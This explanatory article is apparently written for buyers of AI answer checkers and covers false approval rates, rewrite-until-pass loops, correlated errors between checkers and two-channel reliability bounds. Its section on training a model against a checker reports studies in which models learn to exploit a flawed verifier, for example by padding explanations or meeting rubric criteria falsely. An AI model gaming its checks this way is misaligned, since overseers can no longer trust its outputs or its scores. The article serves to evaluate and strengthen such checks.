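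The smaller test, on Ryanair's refund policy, used more varied material: statements copied from the policy, and questions and answers written by a language model or by three people. This is closer to real use, but 62 decisions are too few to measure a low error rate. The extended ConditionalQA set isn't public, so buyers can't inspect its items, but they could apply the same method to answers about their own policies and add errors their chatbot has made.

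### Ask for results by type of error

The mix of invalid items can greatly change how often a checker approves them. Suppose, for example, that it approves 0.5% of negated claims, 4% of answers with a missing condition and 2% of all other invalid items.

| Type of invalid item | False approval rate | Share of errors in the Amazon test set | Share of errors in a buyer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
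| Negated claim or wrong condition | 0.5% | 60% | 10% |
| Missing condition | 4% | 30% | 80% |
| Other | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| **Overall false approval rate** | | **1.7%** | **3.5%** |

The overall rate is the sum of each type's rate multiplied by its share. For the buyer's chatbot, this is 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 4% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 3.5%. The false approval rate has doubled even though the checker hasn't changed. If a third of all answers were invalid in both cases, the soundness rate would fall from 99.4% to 98.9%, and the checker would no longer meet Amazon's target.

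The buyer's mix is plausible. A chatbot built on a good language model might rarely contradict a policy outright but quite often give the general rule and leave out an exception.

For this calculation, the seller has to supply the number of items tested and the number approved for each type of error, and the buyer has to supply each type's share of the chatbot's wrong answers. The buyer can estimate these shares by taking a random sample of the chatbot's answers, having experts find the wrong ones, and sorting those by type. A hundred wrong answers are enough to estimate each share to within about ten percentage points. The seller's larger test is still useful because a checker with a false approval rate of 2% would approve only about two of those hundred, which is far too few to measure the rate.

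An and colleagues' results table gives the ten false approvals only as a total, so the published rate of 1.8% is compatible with different rates for the buyer's chatbot. If all ten were answers with a missing condition, the system approved 10 of 168 such decisions, or 6.0%, and its false approval rate for the buyer's chatbot would be 4.8%. If all ten were negated claims, that rate would be 0.3%.

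A buyer who knows the rate for each type but not the mix can use the highest rate as a ceiling. In the invented example, the overall false approval rate can't exceed 4%, whatever the proportions of the tested types.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Zhao recommends checking the effective sample size, usually computed as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. After reweighting to the buyer's mix, the 186 invalid items have an effective sample size of only about 83, because the 56 answers with missing conditions now carry most of the weight. Some types may also have too few items to be useful. The test set has only four items with contradictory conditions, and a checker that approves half of all such answers would still refuse all four one time in 16.

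Weighting can't make up for a type of error that the test left out. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's errors are invented fees, and the test contains none. The checker might catch all of them or approve all of them. If the other 90% have a false approval rate of 3.5%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The only way to narrow that range is to test some answers with invented fees.

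Reweighting also assumes that the test items of each type resemble the real errors of that type. Deleting a condition from a benchmark answer may leave only the word "Yes", whereas a chatbot that omits a condition is more likely to write a fluent paragraph that states three other conditions correctly. So it is worth also running the checker on the hundred real errors from the buyer's sample. This can expose a bad prediction, though it can't confirm a predicted rate of 3.5%. If the checker approves ten of the hundred, the true rate is very probably higher than 3.5%.

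### How false approvals vary among proof checkers

Studies of language models that grade mathematical proofs provide good evidence of how much the grader and the source of the proofs matter, because researchers can compare the models' verdicts with those of human experts. Many of the models studied have since been superseded, so the variation in their error rates matters more than the rates themselves.

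Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade the same 1,000 olympiad proofs, each with a reference solution to compare against. Experts had passed 341 of the proofs. The published precision and recall imply these false approval rates:

| Grader | False approval rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 95% |
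| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 89% |
| Majority vote of the three models | 16% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 81% |
| Approval only if all three agree | 7% | 78% |

The inputs were identical, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the graders and the voting rule. Even among the proofs that all three models passed, the experts had failed about one in seven.

The information a grader receives also matters. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without reference solutions. The smaller models trailed the leading ones by up to about 10 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of valid and invalid proofs that a model judges correctly. They approved flawed proofs more often, by 13 points on average. Grayzel, whose graders had reference solutions, found no such gap in overall agreement with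 the experts for the best inexpensive models, and suggests that a reference solution spares the grader some of the work. Buyers shouldn't expect good results from a test with reference solutions to hold where no such solutions exist.

Naik and colleagues also tried three sets of grading instructions. With a strict, step-by-step version, most models gave almost no false approvals, but they also rejected many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points. More detailed instructions can also make a model too lenient. According to *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), small models gave inflated scores when they had a marking scheme, because they looked for the expected phrases instead of judging the whole argument. Larger models didn't have this problem.

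The studies also use different standards for which proofs are invalid. In their main results, Naik and colleagues count a proof as correct only if experts gave it 7 points out of 7, while Grayzel also accepts a 6. If a grader approves a proof that lost one point for a small slip, that is a false approval under the first standard and a correct approval under the second.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven graders on university mathematics proofs written by five language models, with Gemini 3.0 Pro in both groups. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs and the experts passed 67.7%, so Llama must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. The share of invalid proofs varied with the subject and the model that wrote them. Experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about differential equations but only 27% of its proofs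 in combinatorics. A grader's precision would therefore differ between those subjects even if its false approval rate stayed the same.

A company might use the same language model to write answers and to check them, so it matters whether models are more likely to approve their own errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested this on 300 short formal proofs, half of them incorrect. A theorem prover wrote 38 of the proofs, and the researchers inserted errors into some of these. Language models wrote the rest and made their own errors. OpenAI's o3 had an approval rate 33 percentage points higher for its own incorrect proofs than for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini's approval rate was 10 points lower for its own incorrect proofs than for o3's. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the o3 difference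 is large enough to justify a bigger test.

The graders differed much more clearly on this set. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of all the proofs, so it must have accepted at least two-thirds of the incorrect ones. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, so it accepted at most 6% of the incorrect ones.

Some differences between inputs don't matter. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) tested three small graders on students' answers in standard English and in the English of second-language speakers. Each grader approved the same share of wrong answers in both versions, which for Mistral-7B was 30%. A buyer can't tell in advance which differences are harmless, but can find out with little effort by testing paired versions of the same items.

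### The Workado case

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged these claims in 2025.

According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado did not build, train or adjust the model behind the tool. Two students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, but the company never tested the tool on such text.

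The high figure was based on real results for academic text. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, by the students Sivesind and Winje (2023), reported that the model was 98.2% accurate on such text and caught 99.7% of the AI-written items. The students also tested it on other kinds of writing and published the results, which the complaint cites against Workado. On non-academic text, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of AI-written items.

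The model detected 53.2% of AI-written texts, but the FTC's announcement gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content in "independent testing". The tests came from the model's own developers, who were independent of Workado but not of the model. An official also called the product no better than a coin toss, but a coin toss would flag half of all human writing too, so its accuracy would be about 50% rather than 74.5%. Still, 53.2% was the relevant figure, and a poor one, for a customer who wanted to know whether the tool would detect AI-written marketing copy.

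The FTC settled the case without having to prove that anyone had made up a number. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if they aren't misleading and Workado has reliable evidence for them, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports. The FTC's commissioners approved the final order 3–0, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the approval to 28 August 2025.

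*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a much better way to test such a tool. The researchers ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT. Applicants then had little access to AI writing tools, so almost any "AI-written" label was a false accusation. Both detectors made very few of these errors at their standard settings. GPTZero's error rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts.

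The error rate was also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays and any of them can trigger a false accusation. An admissions office that acts against applicants needs the rate per applicant. Similarly, a company whose customers ask several questions in one conversation may care more about false approvals per conversation than per answer.

### When to test again

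Old essays are a good test only while new ones resemble them, and the same is true of any test set. Zhao recommends that a reliability claim name the version of the service, the users it covers and the changes that call for a new assessment. For a checker of chatbot answers, the main cases are:

| Change | What it can affect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The seller replaces a language model, prompt or threshold in the checker | Error rates for every type of item | Repeat the whole test |
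| The company changes its policy | Answers that depend on the new rules, and possibly others | Update the policy model and test the affected questions; repeat the whole test if a language model rewrites all the rules |
| The company replaces the model that writes the answers | The number, types and wording of errors | Sort a new sample of errors, reweight, and test any new types |
| The chatbot gets new users, languages or products | The questions and their wording | Test whatever the old items didn't cover |
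| Traffic grows but its mix stays the same | Only the number of false approvals | No new test |

A cloud provider can replace a model without any action by the customer, so the change is easy to miss. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A buyer should therefore ask which version the seller tested and require notice of any replacement.

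When Automated Reasoning checks process a policy document, they merge variables that seem to mean the same thing. If they reprocess the whole document after someone adds a paragraph about contractors, the new text could change how they represent employees elsewhere.

Replacing the answering model can make the checker look worse even though the service has improved. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers, in the same mix as the Amazon test set. At the invented error rates above, the checker would approve about 17 of them. Now suppose a better model stops contradicting the policy outright but still makes all the other errors. It makes about 400 errors, and the checker approves 14. Customers receive fewer wrong answers, but the false approval rate roughly doubles, from 1.7% to 3.5%, because the errors that disappeared were the easy ones to catch.

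Some changes in the cases met in use show up in the checker's routine output. When An and colleagues vetted the Ryanair policy, "NoTranslations" and "TranslationAmbiguous" findings usually meant that the policy model needed new or clearer variables. A sudden rise in those findings suggests that customers have started asking about something the rules don't cover.

False approvals leave no such trace, since they look like correct ones. Suppose a company raises the service requirement for parental leave from one year to two but doesn't update the policy model or the document that the chatbot uses. The chatbot tells an employee with 18 months' service that she qualifies, and the checker returns "Valid". The company will find the mistake only if someone compares a sample of approved answers with the current policy.

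## Allow for answers rewritten until they pass

Automated Reasoning checks don't block answers. They return findings, and the company's own software decides what to do next. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a rewriting loop:

1. The checker tests the chatbot's answer.
2. If the finding is "Valid", the customer gets the answer.
3. If the finding is "Invalid" or "Satisfiable", a language model receives the answer, the finding and the relevant rules, and rewrites the answer.
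4. The checker tests the new version, and the loop continues until a version passes or the software reaches a limit, typically two to five rounds.

At the limit, the customer gets either the best version so far with a warning, or a standard fallback message.

An and colleagues measured the 99.4% soundness rate on answers that the checker saw in only one version. The loop rewords a refused answer and checks it again, then keeps whichever version passes. The 99.4% rate doesn't apply to answers selected this way.

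### How repeated attempts add up

In the simplest case, every version is wrong and each has an independent 1.8% chance of approval, the false approval rate in the Amazon test. The chance that the checker rejects ten versions in a row is 0.982¹⁰, or about 83%, so a wrong answer gets through about 17% of the time. With fifty versions, one gets through about 60% of the time.

Usually some attempts are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for N independent attempts at one question:

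P(a correct answer passes) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here s is the chance that the checker approves an attempt, and a is the chance that an attempt is both right and approved. The first factor is the checker's precision on that question, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. More attempts raise only the second factor, so the chance of success can't exceed the precision.

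The table applies the rates from the Amazon test to ten independent attempts per question. In the middle column, every attempt at every question has a 67% chance of being right. In the last column, the chatbot is always right on 67% of questions and always wrong on the others.

| | One attempt | Ten attempts, questions equally hard | Ten attempts, always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an approved answer | 10.6% | 67% | 59% |
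| Soundness rate | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 94.4% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

The soundness rate falls in both cases because the system approves far more answers. Precision falls only in the last column, where correct answers tend to pass early, so the remaining questions are increasingly ones the chatbot gets wrong. With unlimited attempts, every question would eventually get an approved answer, and precision would drop to 67%.

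Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect when language models wrote short programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests. They also built a simple mathematical model with easy and hard tasks. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, their formulas imply that a program approved on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. Those tests let through a quarter of the wrong programs, so the decline should be slower with a stricter checker. Still, a buyer should ask for precision by round. AWS advises companies to log every round, so the approvals should be easy to sort.

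Stroebl and colleagues also found that if a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, it was best to stop after five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing time was free.

### Why rewriting can do better or worse

Each rewrite responds to feedback, so rewrites aren't independent attempts. For example, a policy might grant parental leave to employees who have at least a year's service and have submitted a form. A chatbot tells someone with two years' service that she qualifies, and the checker returns "Satisfiable" with a scenario in which she hasn't submitted the form. The rewriter can then add the missing condition, which makes the answer correct.

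*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) found that even unreliable feedback can help. Two language models edited the code behind diagrams for up to five rounds, and eight people rated the results. Feedback gave the weaker model 11 to 20 more perfect edits and the stronger one only five more. The stronger model benefited more from a checker that didn't approve wrong edits too early, since a false approval ends the loop before the model can correct the edit.

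But rewriting can also spoil a correct answer. This matters for a checker with low recall. In the main Amazon test, 962 of the 1,510 answers the checker refused were correct, yet the rewriting prompt that An and colleagues used describes the feedback as an explanation of why the original answer is incorrect.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model the damage. If a rewrite fixes a wrong answer with probability α and spoils a right one with probability β, then rewriting every answer changes the share of right answers, Q, to:

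Q × (1 − β) + (1 − Q) × α

Repeated rewriting moves this share towards α / (α + β). If α were 30% and β were 10%, for example, the share would move towards 75%. A chatbot that starts at 67% would improve, but one that starts at 90% would fall to 84% after one round. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher when rewriting stopped once the estimated gain ran out than when it always continued for five rounds.

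A rewrite may also pass because its error now lies in a part of the answer that the system left out of its translation. A wrong answer that passes after several refusals is likely to be a kind the checker often misses. Iyengar found that a third of one model's wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems each passed at least six of eight language-model judges, so a second judge will often make the same mistake.

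A more capable rewriter doesn't remove this problem. Iyengar also compared 17 older models on programming tasks with fixed tests. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, the weakest model mentioned, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes is still more likely to be right if it comes from a stronger model. Both results can hold because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs.

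With weak checkers, the loop can fail badly. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test in which six models answered questions about medical images and received a checker's verdicts over five rounds. Depending on the model, 76% to 98.5% of the answer sequences that began with a wrong answer received at least one false approval. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models.

### Amazon's revision experiments

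An and colleagues compared five checking methods by running the loop on their extended ConditionalQA set. Judging by the published counts, they used 522 answers. When a method rejected an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote it, for up to ten rounds. The prompts differed only in the method's feedback.

| Method | Approved at the start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Unanswerable questions approved, of 14 |
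|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three language-model judges | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| One language-model judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding prompt, judging spans of text | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding prompt, JSON version | 53.6% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 14 |

Approvals by Automated Reasoning checks rose from 55 to 123. If the attempts had been independent, the same approval rates would have produced about 300 or more, so the system evidently kept rejecting many of the same answers. The single judge and the two FACTS prompts approved nearly everything after one rewrite.

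The original human labels no longer applied to the rewritten answers, so An and colleagues judged the final answers with two of the other methods, treating their verdicts as correct. Automated Reasoning checks had a soundness rate of 89.9% when measured against the three language-model judges and 93.9% when measured against the FACTS prompt that judges spans of text.

Both figures are well below the 99% target, and both are based on disputed approvals as a share of all 522 answers. Of the 123 answers the system approved, about 43% were disputed by the three judges and about 26% were disputed using the FACTS prompt.

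The true share of wrong approvals could be higher or lower than 43% or 26%, because both judges make mistakes. Measured against the human labels in the main test, the three-judge method refused about two-thirds of correct answers, and the FACTS prompt refused 29%. Judges that strict could have disputed this many approvals even if every one had been correct. They can also miss errors. In the same test, the three-judge method approved 5–6% of invalid answers, and the FACTS prompt approved 15%.

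An and colleagues point out that their system had the highest soundness of the five methods under these judges. That is partly because it approved the least.

The 14 unanswerable questions provide better evidence, because human annotators had decided that the source text didn't answer them. One approval in 14 is clearly better than 9 or 14 approvals. But that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 31%, which includes the single-answer rate of 1.8% and the 17% from the simple calculation. The count also treats every approval as an error, though a rewrite saying that the policy gives no answer should arguably pass.

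The second experiment used policies from six businesses, with policy models that people had vetted. After three rounds of rewriting, the share of "Valid" answers rose from 9% to 46%. Success within five rounds depended heavily on the first finding:

| First finding | Answers that became "Valid" |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% |
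| Impossible | 0% |

This pattern suggests that the feedback is effective. A missing condition is easy to add, whereas a conflict between two rules usually requires a change to the policy model. But the 46% figure is based on the checker's own approvals. It shows that rewriting makes the system much more usable, but not how many of the new approvals are correct.

### Training a model against a checker

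Rewriting an answer doesn't change the language model itself, but a developer can also train the model on the checker's verdicts so that it produces more answers of the kind that pass. The model can then learn to produce errors that the checker wrongly passes more often.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in an otherwise exact arithmetic checker. Moderate random errors mostly slowed the model's learning. Consistent false approvals could stop its progress or destroy its ability to do the task, even when the checker made very few of them at the start, so the initial error rate did not predict the result.

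In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to explain decisions under access-control policies, which are closer to refund rules. They could list all 124,416 possible situations and calculate exactly which reasons mattered in each decision. One flawed checker tested whether the stated reasons were sufficient but did not penalize irrelevant ones, and the model learned to pad its explanations. By the end, the checker gave an average score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Some other flaws, such as treating similar features as the same, did no harm.

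A stronger checker helps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers. They measured what share of the criteria that the checker newly counted as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With a weak checker, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel can also be wrong, but it had no part in the training.

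Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. Still, their advice to measure a checker's errors on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, is sensible for any checker.

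All these results concern systems that end up exploiting a checker's errors without anyone intending it. If someone is deliberately trying to get a false answer approved, an average error rate is almost useless for predicting their chance of success, because they choose inputs they expect the checker to get wrong.

### The test to request

A buyer who plans to use the loop should ask for a new, independently labelled sample of the answers it approves. The seller or buyer runs the complete loop on questions that nobody used to tune it, with the same rewriter, prompt and limit on rounds as in real use. Experts then label a random sample of the answers that passed. They should compare each answer with the written policy rather than the policy model, which may contain wrong rules. Mixing in some unmarked refused answers keeps the experts from assuming that every answer is correct.

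*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, suggests rescoring outputs with a panel of checkers that the system never trained against. With chatbots, such a panel could help experts decide which approved answers to examine first, but they would still need the random sample because the panel may miss the same errors as the original checker.

The results should include the number of requests, the number of approvals in each round and the number of errors found among those approvals. If the loop approves 46% of requests and experts find that 3% of approvals are wrong, about 1.4% of requests end in a false approval. The soundness rate is then 98.6%, regardless of the checker's score on single answers.

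## Combine the figure with other checks

A company can run several checkers on the same answer, or have another program or a person review what the first checker approved. If two checks each pass 1% of wrong answers, only 1 wrong answer in 10,000 will pass both, but only if the wrong answers that pass the first check are no more likely than others to pass the second.

### Three translations of one answer

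Automated Reasoning checks rely on redundancy, since three language models translate each answer separately. With a single translation, An and colleagues counted 27 false approvals in 558 decisions on invalid items, a rate of 4.8%. With three, they counted 10, a rate of 1.8%. If the three translations failed independently at the 4.8% rate, all three would fail together on 0.048³, or about 0.01%, of invalid items, and the test would probably have contained no false approvals. The observed rate was about 160 times higher than that.

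Requiring unanimity also cut recall from 28.0% to 14.9%, so the system gave up about nine correct approvals for each false one it removed.

A faulty policy model could explain why so many errors survived. Suppose that wrong rules lead to a false approval for 1.8% of invalid items, however well the language models translate the answer, and that each translation independently causes a false approval on 3.1% of the remaining items. The false approval rate would then be about 4.8% with one translation and about 1.8% with three, as in the test. Ten translations would still give about 1.8%, because they would all use the same wrong rules.

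An and colleagues don't report how many of the ten errors came from the policy model, so the true split could be different. Ambiguous wording or a gap in the list of variables could also mislead all three translators. Requiring unanimity helped their language-model judges, which use no policy model, even less. One judge made 35 false approvals, and three judges who had to agree made 30.

### How much do errors overlap?

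Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If their false approval rates are p₁ and p₂, then:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and two checkers that each accept 5% of false claims would both accept 0.25% of them. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept about 1.7%.

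If nobody has measured the correlation between two checkers' errors, the only safe assumption is that the pair is as good as the better checker. If one has a false approval rate of 10% and the other 5%, requiring both to approve guarantees a false approval rate of at most 5%. Multiplying the rates to get 0.5% requires evidence that the errors are independent.

Buying the second checker from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families, using small classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within a family. With another type of probe, it was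 higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as their family.

More accurate models may also make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of benchmarks, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The overlap was greatest between accurate models.

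These shared mistakes can make a majority vote worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed. Requiring every checker to approve can't add false approvals in this way, though each extra checker is likely to reduce recall somewhat.

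The best way to measure the overlap is to run both checkers on the same labelled items and count the invalid ones that both approve. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial test that needs no labels. Both checkers evaluate a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The test misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a good result doesn't show that the checkers are independent.

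### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers had the same hope for ordinary software when they tried N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million new cases and compared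 the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and 0 degrees otherwise. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Copying can't easily explain these shared faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities.

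Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original study covered one fairly small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may help less than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, even when they came from different companies and wrote in different languages.

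Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting easily removes the errors of one outlier. It can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

One remedy is to duplicate the specification as well. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which engineers independently wrote two formal specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the program. A company could have two teams formalize its refund policy separately, then use a solver to look for a case where the two sets of rules give different answers. Both teams might still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

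### When multiplication is allowed

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a case in which two small probabilities can be multiplied. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection channels, either of which can shut down the reactor alone. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and far simpler, so an engineer might believe that its design is free of faults.

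Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. The probability of imperfection is the chance that a channel isn't perfect. Rushby had already shown how this relates to the chance of failure:

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

The vertical bar means "given that". A perfect channel never fails, so the first product is zero. In the second product, P(fails | imperfect) is at most 1. So:

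P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

Now take two channels, A and B, where A has faults and B might be perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. B can fail only if it is imperfect. So:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the events depend on different things. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare the events to drawing balls from two urns. The first urn contains every demand the system might face, and the draw determines whether A fails. The second contains every program a similar team might have written for B using the same methods, and the draw determines whether B has a fault. Drawing a difficult demand from the first urn doesn't affect which program is drawn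 from the second.

If both channels have faults, whether each one fails depends on the same randomly drawn demand. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, each channel fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently on the difficult demands, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of all demands, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give 1 in a million. In general, engineers have to add the covariance of the two channels' difficulty to that product, and they rarely know its value.

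Rushby gives an example in which A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and B has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being imperfect. The system then fails on at most 1 demand in 100 million. Testing can support the figure for A, but nobody could run enough tests to confirm the combined figure directly. The figure for B has to come from its simplicity, from proofs and from careful review.

### The assessor's uncertainty

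The urns describe chance in the world, like the toss of a coin whose bias is known. A real assessor doesn't know the bias. More tosses would reduce the uncertainty about the bias, but they wouldn't make the next toss any more predictable. Similarly, the assessor has to estimate both how often A fails and how likely B is to be imperfect.

These two estimates can depend on each other even though the events themselves don't. If A fails during testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor should worry that B's developers misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that some common problem affects both channels. They assume the worst in that case, so that the system always fails:

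P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With that value, the result in Rushby's example is just over 1 in 100,000, about a thousand times worse than 1 in 100 million, and improving either channel would make almost no difference.

An assessor can also state a confidence level for each estimate. Someone who is 95% sure of the figure for A and 90% sure of the figure for B can be at least 85% sure of their product, since the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most 15%. But the remaining doubt can affect the result far more than the estimates do. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000 and 95% confident in a good figure for B. With no limit on how high the figures could be if the assessor is wrong, the guaranteed bound on the average chance of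 system failure is about 5%. It drops to about 5 in a million if the assessor is also *certain* that A fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 and that B's figure is at most 1 in 10.

Evidence of perfection is also hard to collect. A perfect program and one that fails once in a billion runs look the same in any feasible test. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a weaker standard, "quasi-perfection", which a channel meets if its failure rate is below some tiny value ε. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be small enough for a 99% chance of no failures. If q is the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect, then:

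P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + P(A fails) × q

When ε is zero, this is Littlewood and Rushby's original result. The advantage of the weaker standard is that tests can support it. In an illustration loosely based on Knight and Leveson's data, with ε set to 1 in a million, increasing the number of failure-free tests from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the bound on q from 74% to about 0.01%, but leaves the bound on the probability of imperfection at 76%.

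An assessor still needs some initial belief about the channel, and Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience of assigning probabilities of imperfection. A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper doubted that assessors who might face legal consequences would commit to even a few such numbers. The authors reply that an assessor who can't supply them should refuse, and shouldn't use this method to claim the system is reliable. They are right, because a final figure based on a made-up 1 in 10,000 would be made up too.

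### Could part of an AI checker be perfect?

A language model that translates arbitrary English into logic can't count as possibly perfect, because it has already made mistakes. A single known failure raises the probability of imperfection to 1, so the bound for the whole system is no better than the other channel's failure rate.

Almost perfect soundness might be possible one day, but measured rates are still far from it. An operator who wanted a 99% chance of no false approvals in 10,000 requests would need a false-approval rate of about 1 in a million. Automated Reasoning checks made false approvals in 0.6% of decisions, about 6,000 times that rate.

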